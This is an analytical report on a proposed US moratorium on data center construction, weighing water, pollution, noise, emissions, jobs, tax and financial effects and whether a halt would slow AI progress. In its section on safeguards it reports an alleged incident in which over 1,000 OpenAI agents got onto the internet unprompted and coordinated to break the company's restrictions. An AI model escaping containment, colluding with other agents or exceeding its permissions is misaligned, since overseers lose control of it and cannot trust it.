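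Industry groups often say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study from Virginia. In Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, 91% of data centers withdrew more than that. The sample isn't representative, because it probably consists mostly of very large sites, and the comparison relies on office figures from 2012. The industry's claim could be true of Virginia's data centers as a group, but it is a poor guide to how much water a large new site with cooling towers would use.

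The industry has a stronger case when it says that data centers use little of the nation's water. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) cites an estimate that they directly used 17 billion gallons in 2023, about three times as much as in 2014. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, expect data centers to consume 60 to 110 billion gallons in 2030, or 4% to 7% of what public water systems consume, which implies a total of about 1,500 billion gallons for those systems. The Congressional Research Service also puts data centers at roughly 2% of US water consumption, which looks much too high because 17 billion gallons is only about 1% of the public systems' total, and farms consume far more water than those systems do. The 2030 forecast assumes that data centers will use as much water per unit of computing as they did in 2024. If they cut that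 by 10% a year, their consumption in 2030 would be about half the forecast.

### Water for power plants

Coal, gas and nuclear plants also evaporate water for cooling, so a data center uses water indirectly through its electricity. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate that this indirect use totaled 211 billion gallons in 2023, about 12 times what data centers consumed on site. Much of this water may come from a different river basin than the data center's, and a site that runs on wind or solar power uses very little water this way.

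The estimate is also uncertain, largely because evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs can be counted in different ways. According to Masanet, attributing all of it to hydropower gives 84 liters per kilowatt-hour. Counting only the extra evaporation that a dam causes, and dividing it among all the reservoir's uses, gives about 4 liters. Masanet found that differences in method could change estimates of US data centers' water use by a factor of 24.

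Some of the most alarming consumption figures actually measure withdrawal. Amir (2026), in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, wrote that data centers in seven states consume 10.4 million acre-feet a year. That is 3.4 trillion gallons, or 16 times the national estimate for power plants. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, got the figure by counting the water that power plants withdraw. Many plants return most of that water to the river, although it is warmer.

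The moratorium campaign has made a similar mistake. In its December 2025 letter, Food & Water Watch told Congress that tripling the number of data centers would take as much water as 18.5 million households use, just to cool the servers. At 138 gallons a day per household, that would be about 930 billion gallons a year. Han and colleagues expect data centers to withdraw at most 150 billion gallons in 2030. Even tripling the 2023 totals for data centers and their power plants combined gives only about 680 billion gallons.

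### Dry basins and hot days

A few hundred thousand gallons a day may make little difference in a wet region, where rain refills the river. In a dry basin, cities and farms already have claims on nearly all the water, so whatever a new data center evaporates has to come from another user, a reservoir or an aquifer. Phoenix, Scottsdale and Mesa get much of their water from the Colorado River. Lake Powell, one of the river's main reservoirs, has fallen to about 40% of capacity, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers, Water, and the Strain on Local Resources* (2026). Developers do not seem to be avoiding such places. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis in which two-thirds of the data centers built or planned since 2022 were in areas of high water stress.

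Even there, a single data center may use much less water than nearby farms. Alfalfa in the Arizona desert needs around 6 feet of water a year, so retiring about 23 acres of it would free enough water for the median data center, if state law allowed the transfer.

A water system can also run short of capacity even when it has plenty of water over the year. Data centers with cooling towers use most of their water on the hottest days. Han and colleagues found that a site's use on its peak day is often 6 times its average and sometimes more than 10 times. At 6 times the average, the median site would need about 730,000 gallons in a day, and the town would need treatment plants and pipes big enough to supply it.

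In Newton County, Georgia, one applicant requested 6 million gallons of water a day for a proposed data center, which might have used up the county's entire surplus. Han and colleagues estimate that US data centers could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030. New York City's system supplies about 1,000 million. The new capacity would probably cost around $10 billion, and possibly as much as $58 billion. The AI industry can afford that, but many small towns cannot. In one Wisconsin town, the developer paid more than $100 million for upgrades. Even with funding, adding capacity can still be slow, and a water project in Indiana that will serve a large data center should take about six years.

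### The trade-off between water and electricity

A data center can avoid evaporation by using dry coolers, which blow outside air over sealed pipes, much like a car radiator, but they use more electricity. Evaporative cooling cuts power demand at new data centers in Louisiana by 25% to 35% during the summer peak, according to a figure quoted by Han and colleagues. In a town with plenty of water and a weak grid, evaporative cooling may be the better choice.

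Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, which circulates the same liquid for a long time. Masanet warns that such a site may still use water. The pipes that cool the chips may form a closed loop while a tower outside evaporates water to get rid of the heat. If the outdoor equipment is also dry, cooling uses little water. Filling the main cooling loop of a site with 100 megawatts of computing takes at most about 1.5 million liters, as much as eight homes use indoors in a year.

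Newer AI hardware could make dry cooling more efficient because it can be cooled with much warmer liquid. In Masanet's example, the liquid reaches the chips at 45°C, so a dry cooler can work without refrigeration until the outside air reaches about 40°C (104°F). Phoenix is often hotter than that on summer afternoons, so a data center there would have to turn on its chillers when air conditioning use is highest.

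The Moratorium Act's power test singles out sites with liquid cooling, but Masanet found that water use was generally highest in air-cooled computer halls that relied on chillers and cooling towers. The Act could therefore stop a liquid-cooled site that evaporated no water and allow an air-cooled one that evaporated a lot.

### Whether data centers contaminate water

Evaporation leaves minerals behind. If a site evaporates 74% of its water, the rest has nearly four times the original salt concentration. Nitrate also becomes more concentrated if fertilizer has already contaminated the supply. Operators add chemicals to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. When the water becomes too salty to reuse, they flush it out.

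Most data centers send this wastewater to public treatment plants, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those plants must meet limits under the Clean Water Act, but ordinary sewage treatment removes little dissolved salt. A site that discharges directly into a river generally needs its own permit. The Water Foundation warns that heat and contaminants in discharges can damage streams, and rain can wash mud from construction sites into them.

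These are real risks, especially if a small treatment plant has to handle waste from a very large data center. They don't justify McGovern's claim that data centers are poisoning water. To support that, someone would need to find an unsafe level of a contaminant in a well or river and trace it to a data center.

### Air pollution from on-site power

Most large data centers have diesel generators for power cuts and run them regularly to test them. Some companies also build their own gas power plants so they don't have to wait years for a grid connection. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and fine particles that damage people's lungs.

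The best-known case concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Its gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, power the Colossus 2 data center in nearby Memphis. The civil rights group NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI installed turbines without air permits between August and December 2025 (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). By April there were at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

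The NAACP says the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If they ran at full power all year, that would be about 0.8 pounds per megawatt-hour. A new gas plant with modern catalytic controls might emit a tenth as much, so most of this pollution could probably be avoided without reducing computing. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a figure of more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The higher figure may include more turbines. Both figures are allegations about the plant's emissions and don't measure how much pollution people nearby are breathing.

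Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. On 30 October 2026, federal judge Debra Brown ruled that the plant was not a mobile source and that the regulator's view did not bind the court. She refused to dismiss the case but has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

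Eleven days earlier, Brown had rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the lawsuit on constitutional grounds. Jones (2026) explains in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* that a win for the department could have limited private lawsuits under the Clean Air Act, and perhaps under other environmental laws.

If the NAACP is right, the law already required permits and pollution controls at Southaven, but nobody in government enforced it. Residents have good reason to doubt that new rules alone would protect them. But a moratorium would need enforcement too. Under the Moratorium Act, the Justice Department, which tried to end the NAACP's case, would probably be responsible for asking a court to stop illegal construction.

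### Greenhouse gas emissions

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates the emissions from the electricity used by the AI data centers it identified around the world. It puts the total at 20.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024 and projects 68.7 million in 2030 under current policies, with a range of 60.8 to 73.9 million. The United States had two-thirds of the identified capacity in 2024. The estimate leaves out emissions from making the chips and from producing and transporting fuel.

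Total emissions for all US data centers would be much larger. The US grid emits roughly 350 grams per kilowatt-hour on average, so Smith and colleagues' estimates of electricity use imply about 67 million tonnes in 2024 and 227 million in 2030, or about 1% and 3.6% of the country's current greenhouse gas emissions. Their full range for electricity use would give between 180 and 300 million tonnes in 2030. A cleaner grid would reduce all of these numbers.

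A data center's emissions depend heavily on its location. Regional grids in the United States emit between 110 and 514 grams per kilowatt-hour, according to Xie and colleagues. A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year would cause about 96,000 tonnes of emissions on the cleanest grid and 450,000 on the dirtiest.

Technology companies reply that they buy enough wind, solar or nuclear power to cover much of their use. Xie and colleagues deliberately ignore most of these purchases and count the emissions of the grid that supplies each site. Their method therefore leaves out the emissions a company avoids by paying for a new wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. But if the company buys power from an existing wind farm, or buys solar power while its data center runs on gas at night, the purchase may reduce emissions very little. The companies' reply is strongest when they pay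 for new clean power on the same grid as the data center, at the hours when the data center needs it.

On-site gas plants are harder to defend, because they keep emitting as the grid gets cleaner. Xie and colleagues also modeled a scenario in which the world's grids are on course for net zero by 2050. Emissions from AI data centers still reached 48.3 million tonnes in 2030, more than double the 2024 figure, and the extra emissions from on-site fossil power in the United States were larger than those of all AI data centers in other countries.

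A halt would probably do more than siting rules to limit emissions by 2030, but it would not affect data centers already running, and some blocked projects might move abroad. Limits on power plant emissions would cover the whole power sector, most of which a halt would not affect.

### Noise

Cooling fans run day and night, and gas turbines can be louder. Decibels are logarithmic, so ten times as much sound energy adds 10 decibels, which most people hear as about twice as loud. If one fan produces 40 decibels at a neighbor's fence, about the level of a quiet library, a hundred such fans produce 60, which is closer to a conversation. Low-pitched hums also travel far and pass easily through walls. Noise measurements usually give low pitches less weight, so a site can meet the legal limit and still keep people awake.

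The United States has no federal noise limit for data centers. In nonbinding guidance from 1974, the Environmental Protection Agency identified an outdoor average of 55 decibels as low enough to protect people from annoyance. The average adds 10 decibels to any noise at night, so a machine that runs constantly reaches it at just under 49 decibels. Cities and counties set the limits, often 55 to 65 decibels during the day and less at night, and some rural counties have none.

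Southaven residents have filed a proposed class action over noise from xAI's power plant, saying the noise has reduced their home values and quality of life (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to throw out several claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*). To judge the complaint, the court would need to know how loud the plant is at residents' homes and at what times of day.

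### What rules could prevent without a halt

Noise is probably the easiest of these problems to prevent. A county can require quieter fans, sound barriers and a minimum distance from homes, and set a separate limit for low-pitched noise. Regulators could reduce air pollution by barring a company from starting its turbines until it has a permit and working pollution controls. Local rules are less useful against air pollution because it crosses borders. The AI Now Institute points to a project that moved from Memphis into Mississippi after local opposition but still affected the air in Memphis.

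States have most of the power over water. A state could forbid evaporative cooling in dry basins, require treated wastewater instead of drinking water, and make developers pay for new pipes before they build. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank generally sympathetic to the technology industry, favors state disclosure rules, local watershed reviews and performance standards over federal mandates. Han and colleagues want companies to report their peak water use as well as their annual total. They also suggest that data centers cool with water when the grid is short of power and with electricity when water is short.

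Officials often lack the information to write such rules, partly because water agreements between towns and data centers can restrict what either side discloses. The Moratorium Act's quarterly reports would provide some of that information, with or without a moratorium.

The Water Foundation supports moratoriums to give communities time to study proposals and adopt protections. That is a good argument for a pause in a town whose water system is near capacity or whose state has no rules for on-site turbines. It is a weaker argument for the Moratorium Act's national halt, which would also stop a quiet, dry-cooled data center on a clean grid.

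## Jobs, tax revenue and the economic cost of a halt

A national halt would also stop a lot of work, and some counties would lose tax revenue they are counting on. Supporters of a moratorium reply that few of the jobs last and that the public pays too much for them, and they are mostly right about permanent jobs and state tax breaks. But building data centers employs far more people than running them, and some counties have collected a lot of tax revenue from them.

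### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, shows the usual pattern. More than 1,300 people worked on it at the peak of construction, and the finished site has created more than 300 operations jobs, according to Bahar and Wright, in *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*. When Meta announced a much larger campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024, it made similar promises on a bigger scale:

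| Meta campus | Investment | Construction workers at peak | Permanent jobs | Investment per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpy County, Nebraska | Over $2.5 billion | Over 1,300 | Over 300 | About $8 million |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana (as announced) | $10 billion | About 5,000 | About 500 | About $20 million |

Five hundred jobs would matter in a parish of around 20,000 people, but that is a very small workforce for a $10 billion investment.

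Industry groups usually give higher numbers. *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) says a typical 50-megawatt site supports about 740 local jobs over 20 years of operation, more than twice as many as Meta reports at Sarpy. It also puts construction employment at 5,052 jobs in Alabama and 6,932 in Arizona. Estimates like these typically include jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages. Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that the usual method treats every job opening at a data center as an extra job for the region. This overstates the gain, because some of the people hired would have worked elsewhere in the area anyway.

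To estimate the gain more realistically, economists have to work out what would have happened without the data center. Bahar and Wright studied 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. They matched each one with a weighted mix of other counties whose employment had followed the same path beforehand. Counties that attracted data centers were already growing faster than others, so a simple comparison would have overstated the effect on jobs about threefold.

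Bahar and Wright first estimated that data centers raised private employment by 4% to 5% after five or six years and wages by 3% to 4%. In August they revised these estimates down sharply. *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) reports that a typical county gains about 100 to 200 jobs, wages do not change, and home prices rise by 2% to 5%. Higher home prices benefit owners but not people who rent or want to buy.

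Other researchers are more positive. A study described in Fortune (2026) found that local employment rose by about 0.9% in the first three years after a county's first data center opened, and by 3.5% in the longer term. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* also found gains in employment and payrolls. It used old routes for long-distance cables to help separate the effect of data centers from other local growth. The short-term results may not conflict much, since 0.9% of the jobs in a county with 20,000 workers is 180. The longer-term results are harder to reconcile, and the size of Bahar and Wright's revision shows how much the estimates depend on the method.

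### Tax breaks

Many states exempt data centers from sales tax on their servers. Companies replace servers every few years, so the exemption keeps costing the state money long after construction ends. Virginia's exemption cost about $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Bahar and Wright. AIER's *Plan of Record*, a research plan from a free-market institute, cites a total of $1.9 billion, or more than $200 per Virginian, once local taxes are included.

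Bahar and Wright estimate that tax incentives average about 2% of construction investment for hyperscale campuses. At that rate, Sarpy's tax breaks would be worth $50 million, or about $167,000 for each of its 300 permanent jobs. The real figure could be quite different, because Nebraska's incentives may not match the average and later server purchases could add to the cost.

The cost per job can be much higher. AIER cites an estimate from the subsidy tracker Good Jobs First of about $1.4 million per job in Illinois, where companies invested $5.4 billion and created 339 jobs. That implies tax breaks of about $475 million, or 9% of the investment. This share is larger than the hyperscale average, and Illinois also got fewer jobs per dollar invested than Nebraska got at Sarpy.

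Even these figures hold only if the tax break brought the data center. Bahar and Wright argue that power, land and fiber-optic cable determine where hyperscale campuses go, and that most would have been built without tax breaks. If tax breaks changed the decision for only one such campus in ten, each job they brought would cost ten times as much, about $1.7 million at Sarpy's estimated rate. Incentives equal about 62% of investment at colocation sites, where several organizations rent space, so tax breaks may well influence decisions about those sites. However, Bahar and Wright found that the local benefits of colocation sites were smaller.

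This is a strong argument against the subsidies but a weaker one for a halt. The Moratorium Act would make ending subsidies one condition for resuming construction, but a state can repeal its exemption without stopping construction. Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma are already reconsidering theirs. If Bahar and Wright are correct, companies would still build most of the large campuses without the exemptions.

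### Counties that depend on data centers

The same data center can affect state and county budgets very differently. Virginia gives up sales tax, while its counties collect property tax on land, buildings and computer equipment. The Chamber of Commerce says data centers provided $312 million for schools in Prince William County in one year, or about $3,500 for each of the county's roughly 90,000 students. In neighboring Loudoun County, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, the facilities supply close to half of property tax revenue. Loudoun has used the money to lower the tax rate for homeowners.

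Existing data centers would keep producing this revenue during a halt, but their servers lose taxable value quickly. Suppose a county taxes equipment at 4% of its value and counts a server as worth half its original cost in the first year and a tenth in the fifth. Servers that cost $1 billion would bring in $20 million in the first year but only $4 million in the fifth. Normally the owner would then replace them and the county would collect $20 million again. If the Act's ban on upgrading prevented this replacement, the county's revenue would keep falling and it would have to cut services or tax homeowners more.

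Few counties have a tax base like Loudoun's, and some have given up much of their property tax. In *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) find that officials usually make deals quickly and in private, and that these deals bring short-term construction jobs and revenue but little lasting benefit. They think local governments could now get more, because developers are competing for the few very large sites with access to enough power.

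### What a national halt would interrupt

Spending on data center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*), or about $8.8 billion a month. That rate was 94% higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion*). More work will come from the 136 projects that builders started between January and July, which are worth $84.1 billion, nearly three times the value a year earlier (Guckes and Bell, 2026, *September 2026 Data Center Report*).

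These figures leave out most of the cost of the computers. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $650 billion in total that year, mostly in AI. Some of that spending is outside the United States, and Amazon's share includes warehouses, so a halt would stop only part of it.

Data centers account for almost 5% of US construction spending, and the construction industry employs a little over 8 million people. If data centers needed as many construction workers per dollar as other projects, building them would employ about 400,000 people. The true number is probably lower because much of the money goes to electrical and cooling equipment. The Act would also spare some conventional data centers. Even so, a halt could easily put a few hundred thousand people out of their current jobs.

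Many of the construction workers affected by a halt would find other work. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites widespread reports that businesses cannot get construction workers, and argues that the AI boom is taking workers and materials from other projects. Obando (2026), in *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*, quotes the chief economist of the main US contractors' association as saying that other projects were "being held back".

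Official figures fit this account. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) shows that spending on private offices, a category that includes data centers, rose by about $41 billion in a year while all other construction fell by about $101 billion. Data centers can't explain the whole decline, since high mortgage rates have also held back housing. Those rates would also limit how quickly home builders could hire workers who lost data center jobs because of a halt.

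The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of business investment in AI (Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). An earlier estimate for the same quarter showed investment in computers and related equipment growing at a rate of 37.4% (Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). But GDP measures what the country produces, and the United States imports many of these machines. If a company spends $1 billion on a data center, including $600 million on imported chips, the project adds only $400 million to GDP. Economist James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), on Econbrowser, therefore describes AI's net contribution to growth as more modest than the investment figures suggest.

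Data center construction at October's pace is about 0.3% of GDP. If it fell to zero over a year and nothing replaced it, growth that year would be about 0.3 percentage points lower. Lost spending on American-made equipment, engineering and installation would lower growth further, as would the Act's ban on hardware exports. The direct loss would be large, but probably not enough by itself to turn growth of 4.3% into a recession.

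There seems to be no published estimate of what the Moratorium Act would cost the country. Opponents have made the economic case against a halt in individual states. *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says New York's one-year pause will reduce investment, jobs and tax revenue.

A national total would depend heavily on which estimate of jobs per project it used. Multiplying the Chamber's 740 jobs by the 1,489 projects that 350.org counted gives 1.1 million long-term jobs. Bahar and Wright's 100 to 200 jobs would give about 150,000 to 300,000, a rough estimate because they studied each county's first large data center, not later ones. Both totals assume that the halt stops every project for good. A one-year halt would mostly delay the permanent jobs, although construction workers would still lose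 a year's work on those sites.

### The debt behind the boom

A halt might do more damage through financial markets than through lost construction. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says AI investment has supported global growth but describes its financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then uses the money to buy the chip maker's products, so both companies lose at the same time if demand for AI disappoints.

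The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from financially strong companies. It puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

The $4 trillion covers the companies' worldwide commitments, including debts unrelated to unfinished American data centers, so it does not measure what lenders would lose in a halt. The Bank did not estimate the effect of a moratorium.

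The contracts would determine who bears the losses on unfinished sites. Meta's Louisiana campus, for example, belongs to a joint venture in which funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80%. The venture borrowed most of the money for the project, which had grown to about $27 billion, and Meta agreed to lease the buildings and guarantee part of their value. If a halt stopped a project like this halfway, the loss would fall on the technology company if its guarantee was strong, and otherwise on the investors and lenders, such as pension funds and insurers. Smaller developers without a rich tenant could go bankrupt.

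Falling share prices could spread the damage further. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week in November, though prices have partly recovered. Baker thinks stock gains have been driving much of the growth in consumer spending, so a long fall would hurt shops and restaurants far from any data center. But owners of finished data centers could charge more during a halt.

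A halt would also prevent some future borrowing. The Bank expects AI companies' need for finance to grow again in 2027, and says their demand for capital may already be pushing up interest rates around the world. If the boom is going to end badly, stopping it earlier would leave fewer debts at risk of default. But a sudden federal ban could itself set off the losses the Bank is worried about. Exempting half-finished projects would reduce that risk, but the Moratorium Act does not exempt them.

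### Jobs that AI may replace

McGovern's complaint is that AI models eliminate jobs, so the number of people who build or run data centers is largely irrelevant to it.

The evidence so far points to job losses among some young workers but not across the whole economy. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, their employment had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. A Yale Budget Lab study later that year found no clear disruption from AI in the mix of jobs across the whole economy. Both studies are more than a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

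More recent economic figures give only indirect evidence of whether AI is replacing workers. If it were doing so on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast, but Baker expects productivity growth of slightly over 2% for the third quarter of 2026, below the pace of the 1990s technology boom. Total wages have risen just 0.6% in a year after inflation, so workers are getting little of the economy's growth, but that could have many causes besides AI.

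A halt would not bring back jobs that AI has already replaced, and companies could keep using existing data centers to automate more work. It might slow later job losses by making computing scarcer and more expensive. But construction workers would certainly lose their jobs in the short run, and the number of office jobs a halt might save is much harder to estimate.

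## Whether halting construction would make AI safer

Making computing scarcer might slow the loss of office jobs, but the Moratorium Act's sponsors also want to slow the development of AI itself. In March, Bernie Sanders's office said this would "give democracy a chance to catch up". The sponsors argue that AI is improving faster than anyone can make it safe, and that improving it further takes more compute and therefore more data centers. Because the United States has most of the world's compute, they expect a halt in construction there to slow AI's progress and give Congress time to write rules.

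A halt would probably slow AI down, more so the longer it lasted. But companies could keep improving their models on the machines they already have, and the halt itself would not make those models safer.

### The warnings in the bill

Section 2 of the bill, in the text Sanders's office posted, lists ten reasons to worry about AI, mostly statements by people who run technology companies. Six are about jobs, including a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The only probability given for human extinction is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. Only one reason is about a data center, Meta's campus in Louisiana.

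The bill then lists people who, in its words, have called for "regulation and reasonable pauses". Several of them attached conditions, which the bill includes:

- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did.
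- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the leading developers needed some coordination, along with global regulation.
- The 2023 open letter wanted the pause to "include all key actors", and wanted governments to impose one if that could not happen quickly.
- Elon Musk would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could.
- Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others wanted a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public accepted it.

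The quotations are fair, but they support a different policy. None of the people quoted asked for a halt to data center construction, and a halt in one country would not meet Hassabis's or Amodei's condition.

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman and Musk responded favorably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. The sponsors can now cite stronger support for slowing AI than they could in March, but still not for slowing it by halting data center construction.

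### Are safeguards falling behind?

According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, in an incident that came to light in July. The agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

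Outsiders also have trouble checking what happens inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

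A ban on new data centers would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping, because they did so on computers that were already running. Better containment and monitoring might have stopped them.

### How much AI progress depends on compute

Companies can improve a model by training it with more compute or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithms had contributed most of the recent progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, and some of those models advanced the state of the art.

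Existing data centers can train a model that requires 10^26 calculations. AI researchers usually measure computing power in units of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. If an H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, 100,000 of them would finish in about a month. Several American sites already have more computing power than that, so a halt to construction could not stop companies from training models with this much compute.

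An earlier study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), tried to separate the effects of algorithms and compute. It put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To find out how much of this came from compute, the study compared models within each of three Meta families, because models in the same family share a training method but use different amounts of compute. It attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms.

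By their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. A model that needs 60,000 chips this year would need 10,000 next year. If companies could not increase their training compute at all, the best models would still improve by about 0.3 units a year, so progress that normally takes a year would take about 22 months.

The uncertainty is very large because the estimate of what extra compute achieves rests on only 12 models. Progress at fixed compute could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. A year's normal progress would take five and a half years at the low end and 13 months at the high end, where a halt would hardly matter.

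These figures could also understate the effect of a halt, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They have to test their ideas by training models, and most ideas fail. That is why Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI assistants quadruple a company's research labor and its research compute also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. If only the labor quadruples, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli calculates that the share falls below 50% after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had reason to add. The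 exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the main result does not depend on this particular formula.

Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Companies short of compute would miss some of these gains, though Davidson expects the effect on AI-driven research to be small.

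### What companies could do with existing sites

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, today's equipment would be about 30% of the total in a year and 9% in two years. Most of the compute companies hope to use in 2028 is therefore not installed yet. This is the best evidence for the sponsors' argument, because stopping construction now would affect far more compute than already exists.

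Companies would still have some room to grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the developers of the most advanced models probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If those developers used 40% and took over all the rest, they would have 2.5 times as much, equal to about nine months of growth at the recent pace. They would actually get less, because other customers would also bid for the machines. They could also move compute from serving customers to research, but would lose revenue.

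The ban on upgrades would matter more over time. If each year's new chips did 40% more calculations with the same electricity, a site that replaced all its chips after three years would have 2.7 times as much compute without using more power. At the recent pace, total capacity would grow 36-fold in those three years, so even a halt that allowed new chips would greatly slow growth. If the ban on "upgrading" also covers better chips, as it probably does, American compute would stay level and then shrink as old chips failed.

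Construction may slow even without a moratorium. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Chips are also scarce. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint because new factories take years to build. If money or chips run short, a legal halt would gain less time than the past growth rate suggests.

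A halt could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Companies would have kept improving their algorithms, and they could then fill new buildings with chips several generations newer. If the Act worked as planned, safety rules would be in force by then. But if Congress repealed it without such rules in place, companies could quickly make up the lost time. The Act does not provide for lifting the halt in stages.

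### China and building abroad

When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium bill, opponents mainly objected that it would help China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had warned that a moratorium would be like waving a "surrender flag", and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

The United States starts far ahead in AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is there, and about 10% is in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

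Those shares give a rough idea of how long an American halt could last before China caught up. If American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little under three years. If China's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, China would catch up in about 20 months.

China would probably struggle to grow that fast on its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 without foreign memory chips. One Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

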